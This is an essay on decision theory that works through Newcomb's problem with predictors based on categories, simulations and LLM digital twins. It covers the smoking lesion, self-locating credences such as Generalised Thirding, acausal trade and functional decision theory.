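If a woman knows that she is in the small group and that the predictor expects everyone in it to one-box, she knows that the million is there whatever she does. If she is in the large group and knows the rule, she gives the million a 13.9 percent chance whatever she does. In either case, her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. The predictor is as accurate as before, but she no longer faces Newcomb's problem, because the two theories agree.

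The disagreement returns if she doesn't know her group, which is plausible if the predictor sorts people by brain volume or gene variants. Her choice is then evidence about the group. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in the small group, so if she takes one box, her probability of having the million in front of her is

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77

Only 90 of the 850 two-boxers are in the small group, so if she takes both boxes, the probability is

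0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.23

Neal also considers participants who know their group but not how its members tend to choose. Such a participant can treat her own choice as a sample of one from her group. If there are two equally large groups, R is 0.7, and she has no prior opinion about either group, she should think the predictor has a 70 percent chance of being right about her. If her group is a fifth of the population, the figure drops to 63 percent, because a predictor can do worse with a small group and still have a good overall record.

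A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal discusses, shows how easily a participant can know too much for her choice to give her new evidence. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a student only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She says she is, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she had just heard her classmates jeer at a contestant who took one box, so she could have worked out beforehand that it was empty. If she had recently arrived from a career in military intelligence and didn't know her classmates' opinions, her choice could be evidence about theirs. Even then, she might think her background made her too unusual for Cassandra's record to apply to her.

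No part of a predictor of this kind has any evidence. It models a woman in the large group, and everyone else in that group, with the same figure, 5 percent. The people in the sample did have evidence and believed they were playing for real, so a participant might wonder whether she is one of them. Neal's predictor has to convince her that she isn't. But even if she is in the sample, her choice only slightly changes a percentage used to help decide what goes into other people's boxes. Her credence c that she is a model whose choice determines what goes into her own box should therefore be zero, although some formal methods would assign her a positive credence based on the predictor's accuracy alone. If c is zero, CDT recommends taking both boxes.

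### The smoking lesion

Neal wants to persuade people who would still take one box, and he starts with a problem about smoking. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer. Ahmed thinks she should smoke, since smoking can't give her the lesion, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. But smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

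Ahmed and other evidentialists answer with the *tickle defence*. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and Susan can feel whether she has one. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT allows her to smoke. She is then in the same position as the woman who learned which group she was in.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, objects that a rational person needn't know her own desires. It imagines a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Someone who doesn't know that she lacks the gene, or how strong her desire is, can take abstaining as a sign that she doesn't have the gene. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, which the post treats as bad advice, though its author isn't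 fully convinced that the case is coherent.

Neal removes the craving. In his version everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion affects how people decide, so those who have it tend to reason causally and smoke, while the others tend to abstain. Ahmed considers this kind of lesion absurd, because a lesion that caused smoking would also cause it in people who had never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. He thinks people with such a lesion should still smoke, because they can't get rid of it by abstaining.

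This version resembles Newcomb's problem much more closely than the original does, but there is less agreement about it. In the forum thread *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a commenter imagines a lesion that also weakens resistance to smoking and makes people rationalise it. The commenter concludes that Susan should treat the choice as a Newcomb problem and abstain. Neal's analogy therefore relies on a verdict that people reached about cravings. An evidentialist can accept that verdict and still reject the one about decision rules.

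### One forecast for a whole town

Neal's other comparison is an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Participants know that the share of one-boxers in their town is either R or 1 − R, but not which. The predictor knows which, and it puts a million in everyone's opaque box if most people in the town are one-boxers. Otherwise it leaves those boxes empty.

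Suppose a participant starts out thinking that the two shares are equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

So if R is 0.8, EDT recommends one-boxing, just as it does when the forecast is about her individually. But everyone in town has the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal uses this to answer "Why ain'cha rich?", the one-boxers' usual taunt to two-boxers.

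The taunt applies again when we compare people across several towns. If two towns are the same size, one with 80 percent one-boxers and the other with 20 percent, one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in the rich town. Neal's original two groups show the same pattern. The payoffs below are averages for a predictor that is 77 percent accurate, rounded to the nearest thousand.

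| | Share taking one box | One-boxers receive | Two-boxers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group | 55% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 15% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each group but much worse overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. A causal decision theorist compares people within a group, because nobody can change groups by choosing differently. An evidentialist who doesn't know her group uses the bottom row, because it gives the payoffs she should expect after each choice.

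Ahmed replies to an argument much like Neal's. Pollock (2010) imagined a predictor that relies on a gene people can be tested for. Whichever variant the test revealed, they should take both boxes, so Pollock concluded that they should also do so without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem, because an agent's choice is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test. He therefore thinks it can be rational to choose differently before and after it, and that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

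Neal finds it irrational to pay for information that won't change what you do, and he thinks EDT would recommend paying for it in his version of the smoking problem. But in his two-group example, an evidentialist would turn down even a free test. If wanting the test is no sign of which group someone is in, a person who takes the test and then both boxes can expect about $312,000, because the million is in 31 percent of all the boxes. Someone who skips the test and takes one box can expect $770,000 by EDT's reckoning. The evidentialist doesn't waste $500, but she avoids free information about a box whose contents are already fixed, which many people will find just as strange.

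Neal suspects that people take one box because they have no clear picture of how the forecast comes to match the choice. He describes a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in their religion, their food and the books they have read. The predictor might use church lists, library records or bowling scores. Participants can't tell which of these differences influenced their choice, but he argues that on each possible explanation, the box is already full or empty and taking both gets $1,000 more. His argument is persuasive for anyone who accepts that a choice should be judged by what it causes, but it gives Ahmed no independent reason to accept this.

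### Experiments with invented predictors

Psychologists have tested how people choose when they believe their choice has been predicted. In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), 40 people first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. The experimenters then offered them 20 points in one box and either 250 points or nothing in another. They said that a program from MIT had analysed the earlier answers and predicted whether each person would take both boxes or only the second. They also said that 92 percent of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

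The program did not exist, but 65 percent of the participants took one box. At the accuracy they had been told, one-boxing was worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5, so one-boxing was the better choice under EDT. Shafir and Tversky instead attributed the choice to *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people who are uncertain about an outcome act as if their choice could influence it, even if they don't believe it can.

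Shafir and Tversky later looked for a simple rule that could have made real forecasts from the earlier answers. They found one that correctly classified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. With 20 and 250 points at stake, EDT favours one-boxing once the accuracy exceeds 54 percent, so the two theories would have recommended different choices even with this rule. But as Neal points out, the rule is probably less accurate than these figures suggest, because they tested it on the same 40 people they used to find it.

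He has several other criticisms. The experimenters lied about the program, and the accuracy they claimed differed between one-boxers and two-boxers. The stakes were about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something besides the money. They also had little reason to question the claim or think for long. We also don't know whether each participant had good reason to believe the program's record applied to them. Ahmed doubts that this was a genuine Newcomb problem, because participants may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations, which they could notice themselves. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

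*Realistic Newcomb Problems* takes the opposite view, that sincerely believing in the prediction is enough. It suggests a better experiment, in which the subject takes a memory-blocking pill and hears that her choice yesterday, made with the same pill and the same information, determined what is in the box today. The money goes to charity. This experiment would be realistic, but unlike Neal's categories, it gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box, as the game with the memory-erasing drug also does.

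*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. Naito and Shirado offered people $1 for certain and either $3 or nothing in a second box, and said that an AI system had already predicted their choice. They did not state its accuracy, and the AI made no real predictions. In a first study, 41 of 100 participants told about the AI took one box, compared with 26 of 100 who believed a random wheel had filled the second box. In a second study with 601 people, 42 to 45 percent took one box when told about an AI, and 15 percent when told about a random process.

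Naito and Shirado interpret this as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy fit that explanation poorly. On average, they thought the AI was right about 62 percent of the time. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing only to someone who puts that figure above two thirds. At 62 percent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates. Some may have trusted the AI enough for one-boxing to make sense under EDT, but the averages suggest that many one-boxers weren't reasoning evidentially.

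### Language models that imitate particular people

To imitate individual people, researchers now give a language model (a program that generates text) a person's interview or survey answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. These imitations, called digital twins, use far more personal detail than Neal's groups, so they offer some evidence of how much such detail helps.

The best-known design comes from Park and colleagues, who first released their study in 2024. They compared models given interview transcripts with models given only demographic facts, such as a person's age and sex. They measured *normalised accuracy*, which is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80 percent of her answers and the model matches 66.4 percent of her answers, the model's normalised accuracy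 is 0.83. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists the results for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| What the model knew about the person | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 0.74 |
| An interview | 0.83 |
| An interview and survey answers | 0.86 |

The demographic model gets most of the way to a perfect score with no more information than a category predictor might have. An interview closes about a third of the remaining gap, and an interview plus survey answers closes nearly half. Park and colleagues' models scored lower on economic games, at 0.66, and these games are closer to Newcomb's problem than questions about attitudes are.

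Later studies disagree on how much the extra detail helps. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which twins built from extensive survey data were no more accurate than models given only demographic facts. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the model did better when the researchers replaced each person's full survey transcript with a shorter representation that their system had learned to extract from it. They tested this on people and products the system had not seen before. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one round of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in another. These figures are not normalised, so they can't be compared with Park and colleagues'.

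The results suggest that for survey questions, a modest amount of well-chosen detail predicts about as well as a great deal of it. People's choices may still depend on the details these models ignore. A transcript may contain useful information that a small model fails to extract from hundreds of irrelevant answers. The results don't test Neal's claim about near-perfect forecasts, because none of these models comes close to an accuracy of 0.9999.

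A predictor could use an LLM digital twin for Newcomb's problem by presenting the two boxes as one more survey question. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a prompt that begins with a profile of the person or her past answers, followed by new questions and an instruction to respond as that person. The model answers all the new questions in one response. The woman facing the boxes has no such instruction. She sees a room and remembers her life, most of which never appeared in a survey. The model's evidence, if it has any, is a text about her and a request to answer as her, so she can rule out being the model.

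Like Aunt Bertha's machine, the twin might still write that it can't tell whether it is in a simulation. It does more computing than a lookup table, but nobody built it to follow the woman's own steps, and it may reach her answer in a different way. Five hundred survey answers may distinguish her from everyone else in the country, but the model has no data on her facing these boxes. Presumably it has to rely on what it learned from text by and about other people, much as a category predictor relies on the other members of her group.

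Neal suggests that someone who believes a detailed simulation would have no experiences should treat its forecast like one based on categories. This applies even more clearly to a twin. The woman doesn't have to settle whether language models are conscious, because an experience of reading her profile would not be her experience of the boxes. She could still doubt her location if only beliefs count as evidence and the twin happened to form the same beliefs. If she follows CDT and thinks the chance that both conditions hold is less than about 0.2 percent, she should take both boxes.

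## Treating an imperfect prediction as if it contained copies

An agent's choice can be evidence about a forecast even if nothing in the predictor resembles the agent. Some decision theorists suggest that CDT should treat such a forecast as if it came from a copy, and that the agent should give some credence to being that copy. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) already contains a very loose notion of a copy. It describes two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom may take $1,000. Each gets a million dollars if and only if the other leaves the thousand. For either prisoner this is Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

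Lewis reaches this conclusion by removing what he considers inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come first, as long as the agent can't affect it, and nobody has to make a prediction at all. The million only has to depend on a "potentially predictive process", meaning one whose outcome would justify a forecast. His main example is a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's predicament. An atom-for-atom duplicate would do, but so might a 1:148 scale working model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or of beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

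The replica doesn't have to be a good one. Lewis averages the probability that it matches the agent if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it matches if the agent leaves it. EDT recommends leaving the thousand if this average exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as for a predictor that is equally accurate about both choices. Neal points out that the two probabilities can still differ widely. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so EDT favours one-boxing even though a one-boxer has an 80 percent chance of leaving with nothing. Neal wonders whether people who accept EDT would really one-box in this case.

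Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the replica was, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. Neal finds it strange that writers such as Lewis describe duplicates of the agent without noticing that the agent might be one. An atom-for-atom duplicate in an identical room has the same evidence as the agent, so the agent can ask whether it is the duplicate. But a replica that matches the agent's choice 51 percent of the time is good enough for Lewis's argument, and that rate of matching gives the agent no reason to think the replica shares its evidence.

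### A predictor that simulates half the time

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can treat such loose connections as copies anyway. They look for self-locating beliefs that would let a causal decision theorist follow the best policy, the one the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They judge policies by EDT's standard, which counts everything a policy is evidence for. In one of their examples, the predictor is 75 percent accurate, so by this standard one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

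They imagine that this predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and acts on the simulation's choice. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

To work out its credence in being the simulation, the agent must take a side in the dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a woman wakes only on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, each time with no memory of having woken before. *Halfers* think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, since she was certain to wake at least once. *Thirders* say one third, since only a third of the awakenings she can expect follow heads.

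Similarly, there is one chooser if the predictor's coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and splits it equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, so c is 1/4. A thirder gives equal credence to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation after tails, so c is 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view, with an expected advantage of $249,250 for the halfer and $332,667 for the thirder.

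### From accuracy to credence

The same story fits any accuracy R above one half. The predictor simulates the agent with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise fills the box at random. For a thirder, the credence in being the simulation is

c = (2R − 1) / (1 + (2R − 1)) = (2R − 1) / 2R

One-boxing is causally better when c × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × 1,000. Since 1 − c is 1/2R, multiplying both sides by 2R gives

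(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000

or R > 0.5005. A causal decision theorist who forms beliefs this way therefore takes one box in exactly the cases where EDT recommends it.

A halfer's credence is R − 0.5, so the threshold is about 0.501. The difference matters more when the amounts in the two boxes are closer together. Suppose the opaque box can hold only $2,000 and R is 0.8. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,600 and two-boxing is worth $1,400. For a thirder, c is 0.375, and the thirder takes one box because 0.375 × $2,000 is more than 0.625 × $1,000. For a halfer, c is 0.3, and the halfer takes both.

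For the predictor that sorts people into two groups, R is 0.77, so thirding gives a participant a 35 percent credence that she is in a simulation. But the predictor contains only a percentage for each group. Neal would take both boxes, since nothing in the predictor could be the participant and her choice can't affect the money.

Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open how the prediction depends on the choice. They note that if it were based on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist planning at any later time would want to commit to two-boxing. A prediction based on group membership is similar, since the agent can't change her group by resolving to take one box. The 35 percent credence thus supports a policy that EDT favours but Neal has no causal reason to want.

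The method could also apply to the smoking lesion. Suppose Susan's probability of having the lesion is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Thirding would then give her a 37.5 percent credence that she is in a simulation whose choice determines whether the real Susan has the lesion. The framework doesn't exclude this, because it covers any part of the world that the agent thinks depends on her policy, whatever the mechanism. Few people would accept that credence as a belief about where Susan is.

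### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues describe more complicated connections with a *dependence function*, F. If the agent acts in a certain way with probability p, F(p) is the probability that something else in the world, a *dependant*, acts in the corresponding way. For the 75 percent predictor, F(p) is 0.25 + 0.5p.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who have robbed a bank. Dorothea chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and she counts as defecting if she defects either time. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

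| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea may randomise. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora tends to do what Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea is certain to defect, Theodora still cooperates one time in six, and if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora defects one time in six. Defecting is always worth 2 extra to Dorothea, and Theodora's cooperation on both occasions is always worth 3, so Dorothea's expected payoff is

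2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

This is highest, at about 2.19, when p is about 0.88. Always cooperating and always defecting are each worth about 2.08. The worst policy is to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.68.

Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who runs three simulations of her on each occasion. With probability 5/6, Theodora then does what most of the simulations did, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. A majority of the simulations cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which is F(p).

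*Generalised Thirding* gives each position the agent might occupy a credence equal to its share of the expected total:

credence in a position = expected number of times it occurs / expected number for all positions

Theodora runs six simulations in all and there is one real Dorothea, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation and 1/7 that she is the real one.

If she is in a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, and it is then worth 3. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

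(6/7) × 2p(1 − p) × (2/3) × F(p) × 3 − (1/7) × 2

At p ≈ 0.88 this is zero. Dorothea has no causal reason to prefer either act, so she can keep randomising as the best policy requires. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it can't do better by deviating in the present choice. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the other choosers are exact copies, the best policy is always ratifiable for a causal decision theorist who uses Generalised Thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to dependants like Theodora.

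The best policy is ratifiable, but it isn't always the only ratifiable one. The advantage is also zero at p ≈ 0.36, so the worst policy is ratifiable too. Always defecting is also ratifiable, because if the other simulations are sure to defect, one vote for cooperation changes nothing, and Dorothea would only lose by cooperating as herself. CDT with these beliefs therefore doesn't determine which of the three policies she should adopt.

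### Weights instead of simulations

Some dependence functions can't be reproduced by any finite number of simulations. For example, a predictor might always fill the box for an agent who tosses a fair coin and always leave it empty for an agent who is certain to take both boxes. If the predictor ran N simulations of the coin-tosser, all of them would take both boxes with probability 1/2^N. When that happened, the predictor couldn't tell the coin-tosser from the committed two-boxer, so it couldn't treat them differently every time. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can reproduce a dependence function F exactly only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of all the available acts, with no negative coefficients.

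In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug confuses Dorothea one time in five and makes her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks this is also the probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions, so F(p) for each occasion is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. This function isn't a polynomial. Simulations can approximate it as closely as we like, but as the number of simulations grows, Dorothea's credence in being herself approaches zero.

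*Generalised Generalised Thirding* doesn't need simulations. It considers how quickly each dependant's behaviour changes when the agent's policy changes slightly, and gives the dependant a weight. The credence is then

credence in a position = weight × expected number / total of weight × expected number

A larger weight makes the agent more likely to be that dependant but reduces the effect of its act there in proportion. Cooper and colleagues use weights of 0.8 for the drugged Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who appears twice. Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. Her cooperation costs 2 if she is herself and gains an expected 0.6 if she is Theodora, so its causal advantage is

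(5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6

She should cooperate, and always cooperating is also the best policy. Cooper and colleagues reach the same recommendation for this version with a different model, in which her credence in being herself is 1/3.

They prove that this works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. A policy is ratifiable under these beliefs exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its expected payoff to first order, and the best policy always meets this condition.

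### Beliefs or bookkeeping

Different models of the same predictor can give very different credences. The 75 percent predictor could simulate the agent every time and reverse the forecast one time in four. Or it could run nine simulations, base its forecast on one chosen at random, and reverse that forecast one time in four. The table compares these models with the coin toss, using thirding.

| How the predictor works | Credence in being a simulation | What one-boxing adds if you are one | Overall advantage of one-boxing |
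|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates on tails, fills at random on heads | 1/3 | $1,000,000 | $332,667 |
| Always simulates, reverses one forecast in four | 1/2 | $500,000 | $249,500 |
| Picks one of nine simulations, reverses one forecast in four | 9/10 | $55,556 | $49,900 |

In each row, the causal advantage is the agent's credence that it is real multiplied by $499,000, which is EDT's advantage for one-boxing ($750,000 minus $251,000). The choice of model affects the size of this advantage but never whether it favours one box or two. Cooper and colleagues prove the same for all models that fit a given problem. They also note that anyone can add simulations that the predictor ignores. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation on each occasion and ignored it, Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but her ratifiable policies would stay the same.

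Halving doesn't have this property. With $2,000 at stake and an accuracy of 0.8, a halfer takes both boxes if the predictor sometimes skips the simulation. But a predictor that always simulates and reverses one forecast in five has the same accuracy, and a halfer should then take one box.

The credences in the table are ordinary self-locating beliefs for an agent who knows which predictor it faces. If nine simulations share its evidence, it is one of ten choosers and should doubt that it is the real one. But if the agent knows only the predictor's accuracy, the method allows it to use any row, so it could set its credence in being a simulation at 1/3 or 9/10 without learning anything about whether it is one.

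The credences can also change for the wrong reasons. The participant in the category problem starts with a 35 percent credence that she is in a simulation. Suppose she then learns that she is in the large group, so the million has a 13.9 percent chance of being there whatever she does. The simplest model that now fits contains no simulations, and her credence falls to zero. But if the predictor sorts people by brain volume, she has learned only her brain volume, which is no evidence about whether she is in a computer.

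The weights for Dorothea and Theodora also raise a problem about whose payoff matters. Cooper and colleagues stipulate that each twin cares only about her own sentence. A self-interested woman who literally suspected she was Theodora would have to consider Theodora's sentence. Since Theodora also does better by defecting, the woman would defect whichever twin she was. The calculation favours cooperation only because it counts Dorothea's payoff even in Theodora's positions. Counting her payoff there makes sense for a simulated Dorothea who cares about the real one, but the version with weights has no simulated Dorothea.

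These credences therefore seem to guide the agent's choices without describing where it is, unless the predictor contains something that shares the agent's evidence. They resemble the degrees of concern that a robot might assign to several instances of itself. Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies themselves. As justification, they propose that an agent might identify with whatever acts exactly as it does. That would cover a perfect predictor, but not one that is right 75 percent of the time. To apply the idea to an imperfect predictor, they have to imagine an exact copy behind the forecast and some source of error.

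Their main model leaves out observations partly so that a difference such as the colour of a twin's shoes can't rule out such copies. But an agent who has seen her own shoes, or scratches on the box, has evidence that this model can't represent.

### Poisoned wine and matching coins

The method fails if a tiny change in the agent's policy can make the prediction jump. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance that an agent will drink it, then gives the agent the bottle. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

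An agent who expects to follow this policy is certain that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is somehow in the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to leave the wine alone. Drinking therefore looks better, so the best policy isn't ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every theory of self-locating belief that gives some credence to being each exact copy that exists, treats a choice as making the copy's matching act more likely, and isn't fanciful.

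The problem disappears if the demon runs one simulation and poisons the wine only if the simulation drinks. An agent who drinks with probability p can then expect

p(1 − p) − 100p² = p − 101p²

This is highest when p is 1/202. Generalised Thirding gives the agent a credence of one half in being the simulation, and CDT then permits the same policy. More simulations would detect smaller chances of drinking, but no fixed number could reliably detect every nonzero chance. The original demon would therefore need another method, such as reading the probability from the agent's source code.

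The method also requires the agent and its copies to randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor puts the money in a box at random. If the agent and the simulation toss independent coins, the agent should use its coin to pick a box, which earns 50 cents on average. If the two coins always land the same way, the agent always gets the empty box and would do better to take neither. But whatever the agent believes about the simulation, one of the boxes has at least a one-half chance of containing $3 if the agent is real. CDT therefore still recommends paying, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that there may be no self-locating beliefs under which CDT recommends the best policy.

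### When the unreliable simulations are real

Neal's predictor that follows the majority of three simulations actually runs them. It needs several because it can't measure the participant's brain perfectly, and it adds randomness to each simulation to represent this uncertainty. The simulations might differ because some get distracted at a crucial point in the argument, but Neal analyses only the case where participants randomise deliberately.

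With three simulations, a participant has a credence of 3/4 in being simulated. Her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, just as in Dorothea's case. If everyone takes one box with probability p, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero at the best policy, p ≈ 0.99983, and Neal points out that the policy is stable. If the participant considered a slightly higher p, the other simulations would disagree less often and two-boxing would look better, which would lead her to lower p again.

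The advantage is also zero at p ≈ 0.00017, and below that it is negative. A participant who is sure that all her simulations will take both boxes expects her own vote to change nothing, so she prefers two-boxing by $250 and leaves with $1,000. This couldn't happen with a single simulation, because its vote always decides the forecast. Running more simulations makes the predictor more accurate, but it also allows a causal decision theorist to settle on two-boxing.

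Neal doubts that a convincing simulation would yield a prediction with low accuracy. If a simulation matched the participant's choice only 70 percent of the time, it would be hard to believe that she couldn't tell whether she was in it. He mentions one exception, in which the simulation is excellent but a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the assistant erred one time in four, the participant's credence in being simulated would still be one half, and one-boxing would have a causal advantage of $249,500. If the same 75 percent accuracy came from sorting people into groups, one-boxing would cost her $1,000.

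## A small decision rule that two agents have in common

Two agents can predict each other. Suppose two civilisations are so far apart that nothing from one will ever reach the other. The first wants forests to exist, the second wants coral reefs to exist, and neither cares where. The first has mostly shallow sea, so it could grow three reefs with the effort needed for one forest. The second has mostly dry land and could grow three forests with the effort needed for one reef. If each can work out the other's situation and predict its choice, each might grow what the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. This is *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't interact cooperate because each can predict the other. The table shows how many forests the first civilisation gets.

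| | The second grows forests | The second grows reefs |
|---|---|---|
| The first grows reefs | 3 | 0 |
| The first grows forests | 4 | 1 |

The second civilisation faces the same numbers for reefs, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the second does, the first gets one more forest by growing its own, and CDT therefore advises against the trade. Let R be the probability that the other side makes the matching choice. EDT recommends trading when

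3R > R + 4(1 − R)

or R > 2/3. In Newcomb's problem an accuracy of 0.5005 was enough.

In 2012, a contributor to LessWrong asked whether acausal trade requires a complete instance of each agent at each site. The questioner thought each site must at least contain a model of the other party, but asked how detailed the model had to be. Someone answered that an agent needs to know only the predictor's accuracy to work out what to do. The questioner accepted this but doubted that such a deal could come about in practice, because if every possible agent exists somewhere, every partner who keeps the deal has a near-copy who breaks it. This doubt is serious only if the deal-breakers are common enough to bring R below two thirds, and nobody knows how common they would be.

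### The part of you that decides

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a theory that doesn't need a complete instance of the agent. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on what this function returns. The dependence can be logical, as it is between two distant calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares include logical dependence in a broader relation they call subjunctive dependence. They contrast this relation with coincidence, as when a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

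An agent that follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because when it imagines taking both, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because whether it has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of its decision. It never has to ask whether it is in the predictor's model, which according to Yudkowsky and Soares might be a simulation, a mental picture or some notes on scratch paper. When both boxes are transparent, it leaves the $1,000 even if it sees the million and is certain that it is not in the model. If both civilisations decide by the same function, each grows what the other wants and gets three of what it values instead of one.

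Soares has since described the decision algorithm as a small fragment of a person's mind. You and a perfect duplicate of you would draw the same picture if asked. A predictor that couldn't guess your drawing might still know how many boxes you would take in Newcomb's problem, because that choice may use only a few simple decision rules. Many other minds could contain the same rules, so the fragment exists in far more places than you do. Soares adds that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem uses much more of their mind to choose, so a predictor would have to model more of it.

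He thinks that "you" refers to both of two complete copies of you that have seen the same things, but he doesn't conclude that you are also wherever the fragment is. If the predictor examined only the fragment, he would say that the algorithm, not the whole person, determined what went into the box. The box's contents therefore depend logically on the agent's decision, even though the agent isn't located in the fragment.

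FDT has to explain what it means for a function to have a different output. A function's output is logically necessary, so the agent is asking what would follow from an impossibility, such as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7000. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats it as one of the theory's main challenges, along with the counterintuitive advice FDT gives in some cases.

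### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative. If the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, the two calculators do the same thing. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, and that the same is true of interpreting a predictor's simulation of an agent. With enough freedom of interpretation, part of the US economy might also count as running the agent's algorithm. An agent who follows FDT would then have to imagine a different economy for each choice it considered.

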